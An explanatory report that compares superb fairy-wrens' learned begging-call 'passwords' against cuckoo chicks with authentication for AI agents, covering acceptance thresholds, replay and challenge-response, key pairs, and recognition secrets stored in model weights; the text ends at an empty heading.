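# Learned passwords in animals and recognition secrets stored in AI model weights

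## What a recognition secret has to do

A recognition secret is information that members of a group have and outsiders lack, and that someone uses to tell the two apart. Passwords, military countersigns and cryptographic keys are human examples, and some animals use something similar. The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, raises its young in a dark, domed nest. Peterson reports in *Fairy-wrens Sing Secret Passwords to Their Unborn Chicks* that the adults identify their chicks by a note in the begging call, which the chicks learned from their mother before hatching. A cuckoo chick in the nest also begs, and any food the wrens give it is lost to their own young. A software agent, a program that runs on an AI model and acts on someone's behalf, can face a similar problem. Another agent may contact it over a network, claim to belong to the same group, and ask for cooperation, such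 as access to data that only members should get. Like the wren, the receiving agent can't see the other party and must decide based on what that party sends.

The party that presents proof of membership is the claimant, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Both terms come from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses them in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), its rules for logging in to government systems. NIST's *Glossary* limits claimants to human beings, but this report also applies the term to birds and programs, where the check follows the same logic. An impostor is a claimant that presents itself as a member without being one. It need not intend to deceive, since natural selection can give a cuckoo the traits that let it pass. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it lets an impostor in and a false rejection when it turns a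 true member away.

### Setting a threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

Members don't always give exactly the right sign, since calls vary from one chick to the next, and some impostors are good mimics. The verifier therefore has to judge how far a claimant's sign is from the expected one and accept it if the distance is within a limit, called the acceptance threshold. Loosening the threshold turns away fewer members but lets in more impostors.

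The biologist H. Kern Reeve worked out in 1989 where an animal ought to put the threshold. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, restated his theory with Reeve himself as a co-author. The best threshold depends on how often the verifier meets members and impostors, on what each kind of decision costs or gains it, and on how those consequences combine. In the simplest case the costs just add up. Let p be the share of impostors among claimants, A the cost of one false acceptance and R the cost of one false rejection. If a threshold t gives a false acceptance rate FA(t) and a false rejection rate FR(t), the expected cost per claimant is

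p × A × FA(t) + (1 − p) × R × FR(t)

and the best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest.

Even a verifier that knows its test's error rates exactly needs some idea of what share of claimants are impostors before it can set the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 1% of impostors and rejects 20% of members, while a lenient one accepts 10% of impostors and rejects 2% of members. If one claimant in ten is an impostor, the strict threshold does less harm overall only when a false acceptance is more than 18 times as harmful as a false rejection. If half of all claimants are impostors, it does less harm when a false acceptance is more than twice as harmful.

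Animals do seem to shift their thresholds in roughly this way. Among the studies that Scharf and colleagues list, honeybees admitted both nest-mates and strangers more readily when nectar was plentiful and robbery did the hive less harm. Marshbirds threw out well-matched cowbird eggs more often when badly matched ones lay beside them, a sign that parasites were about. Of 45 papers that took a prediction from Reeve's models, 79.5% reported agreement, 11.4% partial agreement and 9.1% disagreement (the percentages come out as whole papers only if the total is 44). This is good support, but Reeve helped to conceive this review of his own theory (Scharf did the reviewing and the analysis), it is not a formal meta-analysis, and more than three quarters of the tests concerned just one of his six models. In one case where the prediction failed, paper wasps whose nests a parasitic wasp had invaded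 made more errors of both kinds. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with the hosts' ability to discriminate, and an attacker can likewise target a verifier's judgement as well as its secret.

False rejection causes real losses. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism*, an experimental study of egg rejection, records blackbirds losing or damaging their own eggs at 5.6% of 323 nests and song thrushes at 4.1% of 121. A bird cannot recover an egg it has thrown out, but a person who fails a fingerprint check can usually try again or use another method, so designers of such systems lean heavily towards strictness. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a fingerprint or face check to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but only recommends that it reject fewer than 5% of true users, a limit 500 times as high.

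All this applies to signs that vary by degrees. When signs fall into separate kinds, a verifier can keep both errors low at once, as *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in the zitting cisticola, an African warbler parasitized by the cuckoo finch. The species' eggs come in six distinguishable types, and each female lays only one type. The researchers swapped one egg for another female's in each of 90 nests. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. In the whole experiment, one bird rejected an egg of its own. If there are n equally common types and the verifier accepts only its own, an impostor is accepted by chance with probability 1/n, while a member always passes. For eggs drawn at random, the researchers estimated a false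 acceptance rate of 15.4%, close to one in six, against more than 35% in three related species whose eggs vary wholly or partly by degrees. They concede that comparing four species cannot rule out some other difference between the birds, but the 1/n calculation applies to any verifier that accepts only its own type.

A digital key works the same way, with a far larger n. Six egg types amount to about 2.6 bits of information, while NIST requires a security strength of at least 112 bits for authentication keys. At that strength a lucky guess is practically impossible, and a member with the right key fails only if something malfunctions. An exact key therefore nearly eliminates the threshold problem, but the problem returns when the secret is a sign that an AI model has learned to give and gives only most of the time.

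### Why a cheap sign can be honest

The false acceptance rate of 1/n assumes that every impostor guesses, but some may have obtained the secret. If q is the share of impostors who have it, the rate becomes q + (1 − q)/n. For a long key, the second term is close to zero, so the rate is about q, and making the secret even longer does not reduce it further.

A recognition secret can be easy to produce, whereas some other signals are honest because they are hard to produce. A small animal lacks the body for a big animal's deep roar, so the roar is fair evidence of size. Biologists call such a display a signal of quality. *Signaling Individual Identity versus Quality* (Dale, Lank and Reeve, 2001) contrasts signals of quality with signals of identity, using a model and case studies of ruffs, queleas and house finches. A signal of identity distinguishes one individual or group from others, and it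 can do so without being burdensome or difficult to produce. Anyone can say the password at a gate, but the guard learns something from hearing it because few people have been told what it is.

The fairy-wren's note works on the same principle. *Forging a New Link*, a commentary on the discovery of the call, explains that being in a mother's nest is ordinarily good evidence of being her offspring, but a cuckoo breaks that link by laying there. The learned note creates a new link, between making the right sound and having been in the egg, within earshot of that particular mother, for long enough to learn it. The note is reliable because of this history of access, and the effort of singing it hardly matters. The commentary adds that one might expect selection on cuckoos to break this link too, for example through earlier laying or faster learning. A marker of this kind stays reliable only as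 long as circumstances keep outsiders from getting the information.

### Passwords, replay and keys

The security writer Bruce Schneier reported the discovery in *Fairy Wren Passwords* (2012). The comparison to passwords is apt, and it extends to one of their weaknesses. A chick that begs with its note broadcasts the secret every time it is hungry. Similarly, when a person says a password aloud, anyone in earshot can repeat it later. In what security engineers call a replay attack, an eavesdropper records what a true member sent and sends it again, without needing to understand it. NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the claimant sends the same thing every time. Encrypting the connection stops eavesdroppers from reading the password, but the verifier still receives it, and so does a false verifier that has lured the claimant into logging in.

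Challenge-response avoids sending the secret. The verifier sends the claimant a fresh value, called the challenge. The claimant combines it with the secret and returns the result, often by running both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string and can't feasibly be reversed. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. An eavesdropper who records one exchange can't reuse the response later, because the next challenge will be different. This protection requires that no challenge recur while the secret is in use, and NIST requires challenges to be at least 64 bits long.

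An impostor can defeat a bare challenge-response by relaying messages live. The impostor approaches the verifier, receives a challenge, puts the same challenge to a genuine member while posing as a verifier, and carries the member's answer back. Using a fresh challenge each time doesn't prevent this, because the member's answer is also fresh. The member can prevent it by computing its answer from the challenge together with either the name of the verifier it believes it is talking to or an identifier of the connection. An answer computed for the impostor then fails when the impostor presents it to another verifier.

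In the hashing version both sides hold the same value, a shared secret. Any verifier can therefore pose as a member, and so can a thief who breaks into the verifier. This is a practical risk for AI agents, which often use shared API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to use a service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. When ten agents present the same key, the service cannot tell which one is calling.

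A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The claimant keeps the private key and signs the challenge with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. The public key can't produce signatures, so someone who steals it from the verifier can't use it to impersonate the claimant. The verifier must still protect the public key from substitution, because an impostor who replaces it with their own will pass every check. Key pairs also scale better than shared secrets. For 100 agents to recognise one another individually, they would need 4,950 shared secrets, one for each pair of agents, but only 100 key pairs. NIST points out that a signature alone does not prevent replay. An eavesdropper can resend a signed "I am a member" as easily as a spoken password, so a verifier that wants protection has to ask for a signature on a fresh challenge.

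### Weights, checkpoints and instances

For an AI agent, it also matters where the secret is stored. A current AI model consists of a fixed set of calculations and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the model behaves, and training adjusts them until its outputs are good. A checkpoint is a file of the weights saved at some point in training. An instance is one running copy of the model, loaded from a checkpoint, with its own context (the text it is currently working with), memory (notes it can keep between tasks) and permissions (the accounts and tools it may use).

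One checkpoint can run as thousands of instances at once, and an instance may have no record of what the others are doing. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels at which two agents can be the same or different. Two deployments of the same weights are the same model, even if they behave differently. They may still be different agents, because their operators gave them different instructions and tools. Each running process is also distinct from the others.

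A recognition secret can be stored at any of these levels. If training puts it into the weights, every instance of every copy has it. If an operator writes it into an agent's instructions, only instances with those instructions share it, but an outsider who can manipulate the agent through its input may be able to extract it. The operator can also keep the secret outside the model, with a custodian that holds the key and decides when the agent may use it.

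### Four questions to put to any recognition secret

The same four questions apply to a bird's call, a trained habit of a model and a cryptographic key.

1. Who can acquire it? The answer has to cover everyone with a route to the information: eavesdroppers, verifiers, former members, people who handle the files, and any outsider who happens to spend time in the right place. Together these routes fix the quantity q above, and for a long secret q is the whole of the false acceptance rate.

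2. What is duplicated along with it? Someone who copies a password has a password and nothing more. Someone who copies a checkpoint has the secret together with a working model that knows how to use it. Some keys resist duplication: NIST treats a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates it, stores it and uses it where ordinary software cannot reach.

3. What does a successful check prove? Strictly, it proves that the claimant could use the secret at that moment. Anything beyond that is inference. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, recall an experiment in which fairy-wren chicks moved as eggs begged with their foster mother's note, so the note is evidence of where a chick spent its last days in the egg and only indirectly of whose chick it is. For AI agents the gap is wider, because, as Otsuka and colleagues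 observe, a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

4. Can it be changed? NIST tells verifiers not to make people change their passwords on a schedule, but to force a change on evidence of compromise. The rule presupposes that a replacement is possible and that it can reach every member and every verifier before the impostors get hold of it too. A fingerprint fails on the first count. For a secret in the weights, somebody has to retrain the model and then replace every copy still in use, including copies whose whereabouts nobody knows.

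## How fairy-wrens teach a password and check it

The superb fairy-wren weighs about 11 grams and lays two or three eggs in a nest usually within a metre and a half of the ground, according to Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk of brood parasitism*. The female incubates the eggs alone. Around the tenth day she starts calling to them from inside the nest, and she continues until about when they hatch. Her chicks then beg with the note they learned from her. A chick without it may get less food, and the adults may desert it.

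Researchers at Flinders University in South Australia discovered this by accident while using microphones under the nests to record alarm calls, Scientific American reported. Sonia Kleindorfer, who led the work, told the magazine that biologists already knew that fairy-wrens discriminated against cuckoo chicks because of their foreign begging calls. Nobody had known that the wren chicks learned their own calls before hatching.

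The incubation call lasts about 1.2 seconds and consists of two kinds of short sound, which the researchers label A and B. An A element is a single drop in pitch, less than a tenth of a second long. A B element is longer, with a pitch that rises and falls in a wave and then drops at the end. Females combine the two in various ways, such as AABAAAB and BBBBBA, two of the calls that Kleindorfer and colleagues list in their 2024 study. The B element seems to differ consistently from one female to the next, and it is the part that the begging call resembles. It is therefore the signature element, the part of the call that can serve as a recognition secret.

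### Five days for a wren, two for a cuckoo

*Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens Reveals Intruder Cuckoo Nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) announced the discovery. In the timetable that *Forging a New Link* takes from that paper, the female starts calling on day 10 of incubation, a cuckoo egg hatches on day 12 and the wren eggs hatch on day 15. A wren embryo therefore hears the call for about five days and a cuckoo embryo for about two. Later papers from the same group report that wrens hatch around day 14, which gives them about four days, still twice as long as the cuckoo.

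Hatching early helps a cuckoo chick throw out the wren's own brood, but it also gives the embryo less time to hear the call. Suppose a cuckoo lays its egg d days after the wren starts incubating, and the wren times her calling by her own eggs. The cuckoo egg hatches on day 12 + d of incubation, so the embryo hears the call for 2 + d days and hatches 3 − d days before the wren chicks. If the egg were laid three days late, the embryo would hear the call for as long as a wren embryo does, but it would have no head start. Laying before incubation starts would gain the cuckoo nothing, because an egg does not develop until a bird warms it.

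It is less certain that the short window stops cuckoos from learning the note. *A Mother's Secret Password*, a summary of the discovery in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, presents this as the researchers' belief, and Science News' *Birds have clever solution for a cuckoo conundrum* reported in 2014 that scientists weren't sure of the reason.

One of the group's results fits the explanation poorly. *Females that experience threat are better teachers* (Kleindorfer, Evans and Colombelli-Négrel, 2014) cites the group's earlier finding that when a female called more, her wren chicks copied her more closely, but cuckoo chicks did not. If cuckoo embryos were learning the note and only ran out of time, those whose foster mothers called more should have copied it more closely too.

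A rough count of calls raises the same doubt. Kleindorfer, Hoi and colleagues (2014), in *The cost of teaching embryos in superb fairy-wrens*, recorded an average of 23.3 calls an hour at one site in 2009 and 9.8 at the same site in 2012. If females call for twelve hours a day, a cuckoo embryo in 2009 would have heard about 560 calls in two days, and a wren embryo in 2012 about 590 in five. The real difference is probably larger, since females call more late in incubation, after a cuckoo has hatched. Still, the number of calls alone does not clearly separate the two species. Cuckoo embryos may need to hear the call at a later stage of development, or they may not learn sounds in this way at all. The evidence on cuckoos is also limited. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* notes that very few of the nests in the 2012 study contained a cuckoo.

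### Moving eggs between nests

Researchers in the 2012 study first recorded 15 nests continuously. Females gave the incubation call while sitting on eggs and stopped after hatching. Chicks in different nests begged differently, and each brood's begging contained the key element of its mother's call. The researchers then cross-fostered chicks by moving eggs between nests during incubation. Colombelli-Négrel told All About Birds, in *Baby birds learn calls from their mothers while still in the egg*, that they did this to separate learning from genetic predisposition. The fostered chicks' calls were most similar to the foster mother's and less similar to the genetic mother's. Cuckoo chicks' calls were the least similar of all.

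This step has the strongest support in the sequence because the researchers chose which female each embryo would hear. If calls were inherited, a chick's call would have matched its genetic mother's wherever it hatched.

The moderate match with the genetic mother could reflect some inheritance, but it doesn't have to. All superb fairy-wrens give a B element of the same general shape, so any wren chick's call should resemble any wren female's more than a cuckoo chick's does. Comparing the fostered chicks' calls with those of females that were neither their genetic nor their foster mothers would show how much of the match comes from this shared shape.

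The fostered chicks probably learned the note in the egg, although the swap alone does not prove it. They stayed with their foster mothers after hatching and could have learned it then. The nest recordings make this unlikely, because superb fairy-wren females usually stop calling on the day of hatching, which leaves the chicks little to copy.

Chicks of the red-backed fairy-wren, a close relative, also copy the mother's B element, but it is less clear when they learn it. Most females keep calling, at a lower rate, until five or six days after the eggs hatch, so Kleindorfer and colleagues do not claim that red-backed chicks learn only in the egg. Chicks copied more closely when their mother had called more during incubation, but not when she had called more after hatching, which suggests that the days before hatching matter most.

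### Heartbeats inside the shell

To learn its mother's note, an embryo must be able to hear it and tell it from other sounds. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and Kleindorfer tested this in 2014 by measuring heart rates through the eggshell. An embryo's heart slows briefly when the embryo attends to a sound. The slowing fades as the sound is repeated, an effect called habituation. If a different sound then brings the slowing back, the embryo has distinguished the two.

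IFLScience's *Baby Wrens Learn While They're Still in the Egg* (2014) described one part of the work, in which the researchers played three kinds of sound to 43 eggs between 9 and 13 days old. National Geographic (2014) reported 60 eggs in the whole study. The embryos became used to one female's calls and responded again when they heard another's. The researchers found no sign that embryos could tell sounds apart before day 10, about when the calling begins.

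These results show that the embryos can hear and briefly remember a sound, which they need to do to learn the note, but not that they will reproduce what they heard. In *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on birds that learn their calls and birds whose calls seem to be inborn. They measured the heart-rate response in 109 eggs and habituation in 138 embryos. Colombelli-Négrel told Science News (*Some birds learn to recognize calls while still in their eggs*) that the team had expected to find evidence of learning in the songbirds but not in quail or penguins. Quail and penguin embryos habituated too. This kind of test therefore can't rule out that a cuckoo embryo learns to recognize its foster mother's call but hatches unable to produce it.

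Kleindorfer and colleagues used the same method to find out which part of the call the embryos respond to. They built artificial calls from one female's recordings and played five A elements to 14 superb fairy-wren embryos and five B elements to 13 others. The embryos' hearts slowed more after the B elements (P = .004). If the two elements had the same effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

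Both calls had the same number of elements and the same gaps between them. But a B element is by definition longer than an A element, so five B elements contain more sound than five A elements, and the embryos may have responded partly to that. In a second experiment, in 2022, sixteen embryos each heard six calls, ranging from five B elements to five A elements, and their heart-rate response did not change reliably with the mixture (P = .159). The calls came only ten seconds apart, so habituation may have obscured an effect. So far, the evidence that embryos respond more to the signature element comes mainly from the 27 embryos in the first experiment.

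Superb fairy-wren mothers include other elements in their calls besides the B element, which seems odd if the B element is what they are teaching. In the 2024 study, 54% of 181 calls began with A elements. The researchers suggest that the variety may keep embryos from habituating to the B element, and they propose an experiment to test this.

### Measuring how good a copy is

To say that one chick copies better than another, the researchers need a number. They start from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time along one axis, pitch along the other and shading for loudness. A program lays the spectrogram of the mother's B element over that of a chick's begging call and slides one past the other in small steps of time. At each step it calculates how well the two patterns correlate, and it keeps the best value. If M(f, t) is the strength of the mother's sound at frequency f and time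 t, and N(f, t) that of the chick's, the score is

s = max over τ of corr[M(f, t), N(f, t + τ)]

where τ is the shift in time. The score runs from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. Without the sliding, two identical sounds would score badly whenever one recording started a moment later than the other. In the 2024 study, the researchers took two to five B elements from each mother and two to five begging calls from her nest, and averaged the scores. They call the result copy similarity.

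Copy similarity measures how closely recordings resemble each other, but a wren may weigh some features of a call more heavily than the program does. A score of 0.6 therefore does not show whether a parent would accept the chick. To find the parents' acceptance threshold, researchers would have to vary the call in steps and observe the parents' responses.

The 2024 study covered 624 calls from 125 females in 12 populations of eight species from the fairy-wren family. Every female called in the nest and produced a B element, although about 4% of individual calls lacked it. The researchers identified the B element partly by its resemblance to chicks' begging calls, which makes its presence in every female less remarkable. However the B element is defined, all eight species call to their eggs, which suggests to the researchers that the habit is ancestral, at least in this family.

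The researchers had recordings of both mother and chicks from 86 nests, and they looked for features of the mother's calls that were associated with closer copying. Chicks copied better when their mother produced fewer elements per second and put fewer other notes before her first B element. The tempo result fits what is known from other species, since humans talk more slowly to infants and zebra finches sing to their young with longer pauses. But the effect is modest, as tempo and introductory notes together explained 14% of the variation in copy similarity, or 20% when differences between populations were included.

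Two mother-and-chick pairs with very low scores, 0.24 and 0.28, strongly influenced the trends. When the researchers raised both scores to 0.42, their cut-off for outliers, the tempo effect hardly changed. A one standard deviation increase in tempo was still associated with a copy 0.23 standard deviations worse, compared with 0.25 before. The effect of introductory notes fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

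Even the tempo result is a correlation. Mothers that call slowly might also pass on genes that make their chicks good imitators, and the researchers say they cannot exclude this. Moving eggs between slow and fast callers, or playing the same call to embryos at different speeds, would help separate the two explanations.

In the 2024 analysis, the amount of calling did not help predict how closely chicks copied the call. This seems to conflict with the group's earlier finding that superb fairy-wren females who called more had chicks with closer copies. The two results may be compatible, since the 2024 analysis pooled eight species and estimated each female's calling rate from a short recording. Still, the broadest data set does not support a general rule that more teaching leads to better copying in these birds.

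### How the parents check

In the 2012 study, researchers played begging calls through a loudspeaker at nests. The adults responded more to the calls of chicks hatched in their own nest than to those of other wren chicks or cuckoos. Because the calls came from a loudspeaker, the adults must have told them apart by sound, which bears directly on how they choose which chicks to feed.

It leaves open what the adults compare the begging with. They might compare it with the mother's own B element, as the password account requires, or with the begging they have grown used to since the eggs hatched. Chicks from their own nest would pass either test. A cuckoo would not, or not for long: a cuckoo chick that has the nest to itself would become familiar within days, while a note learned only in the egg would stay out of its reach. (Cuckoo chicks can also adjust their begging to suit their hosts after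 hatching, as ten Cate (2021), in *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, describes.)

An experiment with red-backed fairy-wrens comes closer to an answer. At nine nests without cuckoos, researchers played begging calls from chicks of other nests, matched in age to the resident brood. Some of these calls were closer than others to the resident female's B element, and females were more likely to complete a feed when the match was closer. Familiarity with the individual chicks cannot explain this, because all of them were strangers. Familiarity with the sound of her own brood could still play a part, because a stranger that sounds like the mother also sounds like her chicks. The sample of nine nests is also small.

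Parents may also feed better copiers more for a reason unrelated to cuckoos. The researchers have speculated that a close copy marks a vigorous chick that learns well and is therefore worth a parent's effort. If so, the note is partly a signal of quality, and a parent might feed a poor copier less without doubting that the chick is its own. The feeding experiments can't be used to distinguish this from a check of identity.

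The father and any helpers at the nest also bring food, so they need to know the note to check it. The *National Geographic* account of the discovery describes how the female's partner learns the call. According to Kleindorfer and colleagues, between 70% and 95% of superb fairy-wren nests contain at least one chick fathered by an outside male. These chicks also beg with the right note, so the check can protect the father from feeding a cuckoo but not from feeding another male's chick.

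Kleindorfer and colleagues also report an unpublished observation that a female arriving with food gives a call resembling her A element, and the chicks answer with begging that resembles her B element. They propose that embryos learn to associate the two sounds by hearing them together, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. This check looks a little like challenge-response, but the mother's call is the same every time, so it gives no protection against replay.

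Desertion is the least well supported step. Kleindorfer and colleagues wrote in 2013 that parents use the password to decide whether to feed a chick or abandon it, and wrens do desert some cuckoo chicks. But the playback experiments measured feeding, and the claim that a missing note makes the adults leave the nest is inferred from those experiments.

### The price of calling

More calling may improve the nestlings' copy of the password, but Kleindorfer and colleagues found in 2014 that it also goes with a higher risk of predation. Across 42 natural nests, females had called an average of 11.4 times an hour at the 33 nests that survived incubation and 18.3 times an hour at the nine that predators robbed.

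This comparison can't show that the calling attracted the predators, because females that call often may differ in other ways. So the researchers also set out 100 artificial domed nests, each with a quail egg and a loudspeaker. They played incubation calls at half the nests for five hours every morning over three days and left the other speakers silent.

| Calls played per hour | Nests | Nests robbed | Share robbed | Robbed during the five-hour sessions |
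|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 | 8% | 0 of 4 |
| 15 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4 of 8 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 18 of 20 |

Vegetation cover did not differ significantly between the groups, and most of the predation at the noisiest nests happened while the calls were playing. These results are hard to explain unless predators were following the sound.

The experiment may overstate the risk at natural nests. Thirty calls an hour is more than the average in any season the group recorded. The loudspeakers kept calling when a predator came near, whereas a female might stop, and no bird was there to defend the egg. Predators took nine of the 42 natural nests (21%) during incubation, compared with 40% of artificial nests with a typical call rate. Because the control speakers were silent, the experiment also does not show that incubation calls are riskier than other sounds. *Female in-nest chatter song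 increases predation* (Kleindorfer, Evans and Mahr, 2016) found that ordinary song from inside the nest raises the risk as well. In red-backed fairy-wrens, a smaller sample of 28 nests showed little connection between calling and predation.

Females seem to call more when the threat from cuckoos is greater. *Females that experience threat are better teachers* reports that female superb fairy-wrens raised their call rate after researchers played the song of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, the species' main parasite, near their nests. That result is experimental, but the study's finding that copies were closer where females called more is a correlation. The evidence from the red-backed species is again weaker, because its call rates did not rise significantly in years with more cuckoos.

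The risk from predators also bears on whether the calling counts as teaching. The biologists Caro and Hauser proposed in 1992 that an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour in the presence of a pupil, gets no immediate benefit from this or is worse off for it, and the pupil acquires a skill or information it can use. Kleindorfer and colleagues argue that fairy-wrens now meet all of these conditions. The females call more as the embryos develop, the calls attract predators, and the chicks get more food.

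It is harder to see how defence against cuckoos alone could make up for the danger of calling. If the results from artificial nests hold for real ones, a female that calls 15 times an hour loses an extra 32 clutches in every hundred. Where cuckoos visit only a few nests in a hundred, catching every one would not make up for that loss. Each catch also brings a limited gain. If the cuckoo has already thrown out the wrens' own chicks, the parents avoid the work of raising it and save some time for another clutch, but they have still lost the brood. Either the true risk is far smaller than at the artificial nests, or the note has other benefits, such as the extra food that good copiers receive.

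Kleindorfer and colleagues predict that females will call little where predators are common and a lot where cuckoos are common. Where both are common, they expect selection to favour more efficient teaching, with fewer calls and more signature elements in each.

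## How well learned animal passwords keep outsiders out

Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003) that superb fairy-wrens around Canberra deserted 40% of nests that held a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. When the lone chick was a shining bronze-cuckoo, a species that only occasionally lays in fairy-wren nests, the wrens deserted every time. They never deserted a brood of their own.

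As a test of identity, desertion therefore had a false acceptance rate of 60% against Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, the wrens' main parasite, and 0% against the shining bronze-cuckoo, an occasional one. Noh, Gloag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Imperfect mimicry of host begging calls by a brood parasitic cuckoo* that Horsfield's chicks beg like wren chicks and shining bronze-cuckoo chicks do not. This is consistent with wrens identifying chicks by their calls, but the comparison covers only two species, which may also differ in other ways that wrens can notice.

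Desertion comes late, after the cuckoo chick has thrown out the wrens' own young. In *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, Langmore and Kilner (2010) argue that wrens rely on this defence, the one that loses them the most, because cuckoos usually get past the others. Wrens also mob adult cuckoos near the nest. They can bury or abandon a cuckoo's egg, as Turner, Langmore and colleagues describe, though they very rarely do. The 40% therefore counts only cuckoos that had already passed every earlier defence, and the share of all cuckoo attempts that fail is presumably higher.

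### The call or the circumstances

The wrens' perfect record with their own broods does not by itself show that they recognise their chicks. A wren brood usually has two or three chicks, while a cuckoo chick is alone, so a wren that only counted chicks would also desert cuckoos and keep its own young. A fairer test compares a lone cuckoo with a lone wren chick, and wrens do sometimes abandon a single chick of their own. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues (2009) studied these decisions in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, using 20 years of observations, a cross-fostering experiment and an experiment that reduced brood size. They concluded that a female facing a lone chick combines what she has learned about chicks with outside evidence.

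When adult cuckoos were about and the risk of parasitism was higher, females became more likely to abandon single nestlings, which is the shift in acceptance threshold that Reeve's theory predicts. Experienced females were more likely than first-time mothers both to abandon a lone cuckoo and to keep a lone wren chick. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, so experienced females must have had better information.

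Some of that information may concern adult cuckoos. Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, showed wrens a freeze-dried cuckoo at four sites within 3.5 kilometres of one another. Wrens at the two heavily parasitized sites mobbed it intensely, while those at the two sites where cuckoos were rare hardly reacted. Birds that had met cuckoos before mobbed the specimen even where no cuckoos were present at the time. Local genetic differences are unlikely to explain these results because the sites were so close together, and the researchers concluded that wrens learn to recognise cuckoos. A female that doesn't recognise cuckoos can't limit her desertions to seasons when they are present, so she would make more mistakes with both cuckoo chicks and her own. The researchers could not say whether first-time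 mothers make errors because they don't recognise cuckoos or because they are unfamiliar with their own species' chicks.

The password alone doesn't easily explain the effect of experience. A first-time mother gives the incubation call herself, so she already has the note to compare with her chicks' calls. If she relied only on that comparison, she should do about as well as a female that has bred before.

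The password does solve a problem that a wren would face if she relied on experience alone. Noh, Gloag and Langmore (2018), in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, describe the theoretical problem with a host learning what its chicks are like from the first brood it raises. If that brood is a cuckoo, the host learns the wrong pattern and rejects its own young from then on. Security engineers accept the same risk in "trust on first use" systems, which accept and remember whatever key a new contact first presents. A wren mother avoids this risk if she compares chicks' calls with her own, because she has her call before any chick arrives.

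The two accounts can both be true. A wren could use the call to judge how well a chick matches, while the size of the brood and the presence of cuckoos determine how good a match she requires. Wrens desert every lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick but fewer than half of the lone Horsfield's chicks. Neither the number of chicks nor the sight of a cuckoo obviously explains this difference, so wrens probably notice something about the chick itself. That could be the signature element, but it could also be how the chick's begging compares with that of wrens in general, or how the chick looks.

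An experiment using only wren chicks could separate these possibilities. Researchers would leave a single chick in each nest. In some nests the chick would have learned the resident female's note, and in others it would have learned another female's note, because the researchers had moved its egg just before hatching. They would place a stuffed cuckoo near half the nests of each kind and record desertions, which the feeding experiments did not measure. If wrens go only by circumstances, the chick's note should make no difference. If they check the password, they should desert more of the chicks with a foreign note, and if they combine the two, that difference should be greatest where they have seen a cuckoo. Every chick would be a wren, so the adults could not identify the foreign ones by their appearance or the general sound of their begging.

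### An impostor that learns from the verifier

Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can improve their imitation of a host's begging calls after they hatch. Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, moved eggs of this cuckoo to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, which it parasitizes less often than fairy-wrens. The chicks at first begged like fairy-wrens, but their calls then became more variable and soon resembled those of thornbill chicks.

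The cuckoo chicks had no thornbill chicks to copy, since a cuckoo chick evicts its nest-mates soon after hatching, so the researchers concluded that the foster parents had shaped the calls. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, the parents most likely brought more food after a call that sounded like a thornbill's, so the chick gave that kind of call more often. The same review describes supporting evidence from the common cuckoo, whose hosts fed at different rates when researchers played them different types of begging. Not every cuckoo species can match its host's chicks. Great spotted cuckoos raised by different hosts varied somewhat in the number of notes per call, but the pitch and timing of their notes came no closer to those of the host's chicks.

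In security terms, the cuckoo is guessing a secret with feedback from the verifier, which is far easier than guessing without feedback. Suppose a call has four features and each can take five values, giving 625 possible calls. An impostor that hears only "yes" or "no" to the whole call needs 313 guesses on average. If the response improves whenever a single feature is right, the impostor can correct the features one at a time and needs at most 17 guesses. The 1/n calculation for a false acceptance assumes that the verifier reveals nothing about how close a wrong guess is.

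When a parent brings a little more food to a chick with a slightly better call, the chick can learn a good deal about which call works. A chick whose parents desert it can't use that feedback because it gets no second try. A cuckoo in a fairy-wren nest therefore needs a passable call before it has had time to learn one, which may be why the chicks start out with the call of their most common host. A verifier that checks software agents can take equivalent precautions by giving the same refusal to every wrong answer and limiting the number of attempts.

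The thornbill experiment shows that a cuckoo can learn to sound like another species' chicks, but not that it can learn the note of one particular fairy-wren female, as the password account requires. In principle, it could learn that note the same way if the female fed it more when its call more closely matched her own B element. In the 2012 password study, however, cuckoo chicks matched their foster mothers less well than any wren chicks did. Either the parents' feeding gives too weak a signal about the B element or the cuckoo cannot produce it accurately.

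### When the impostor's copy is imperfect

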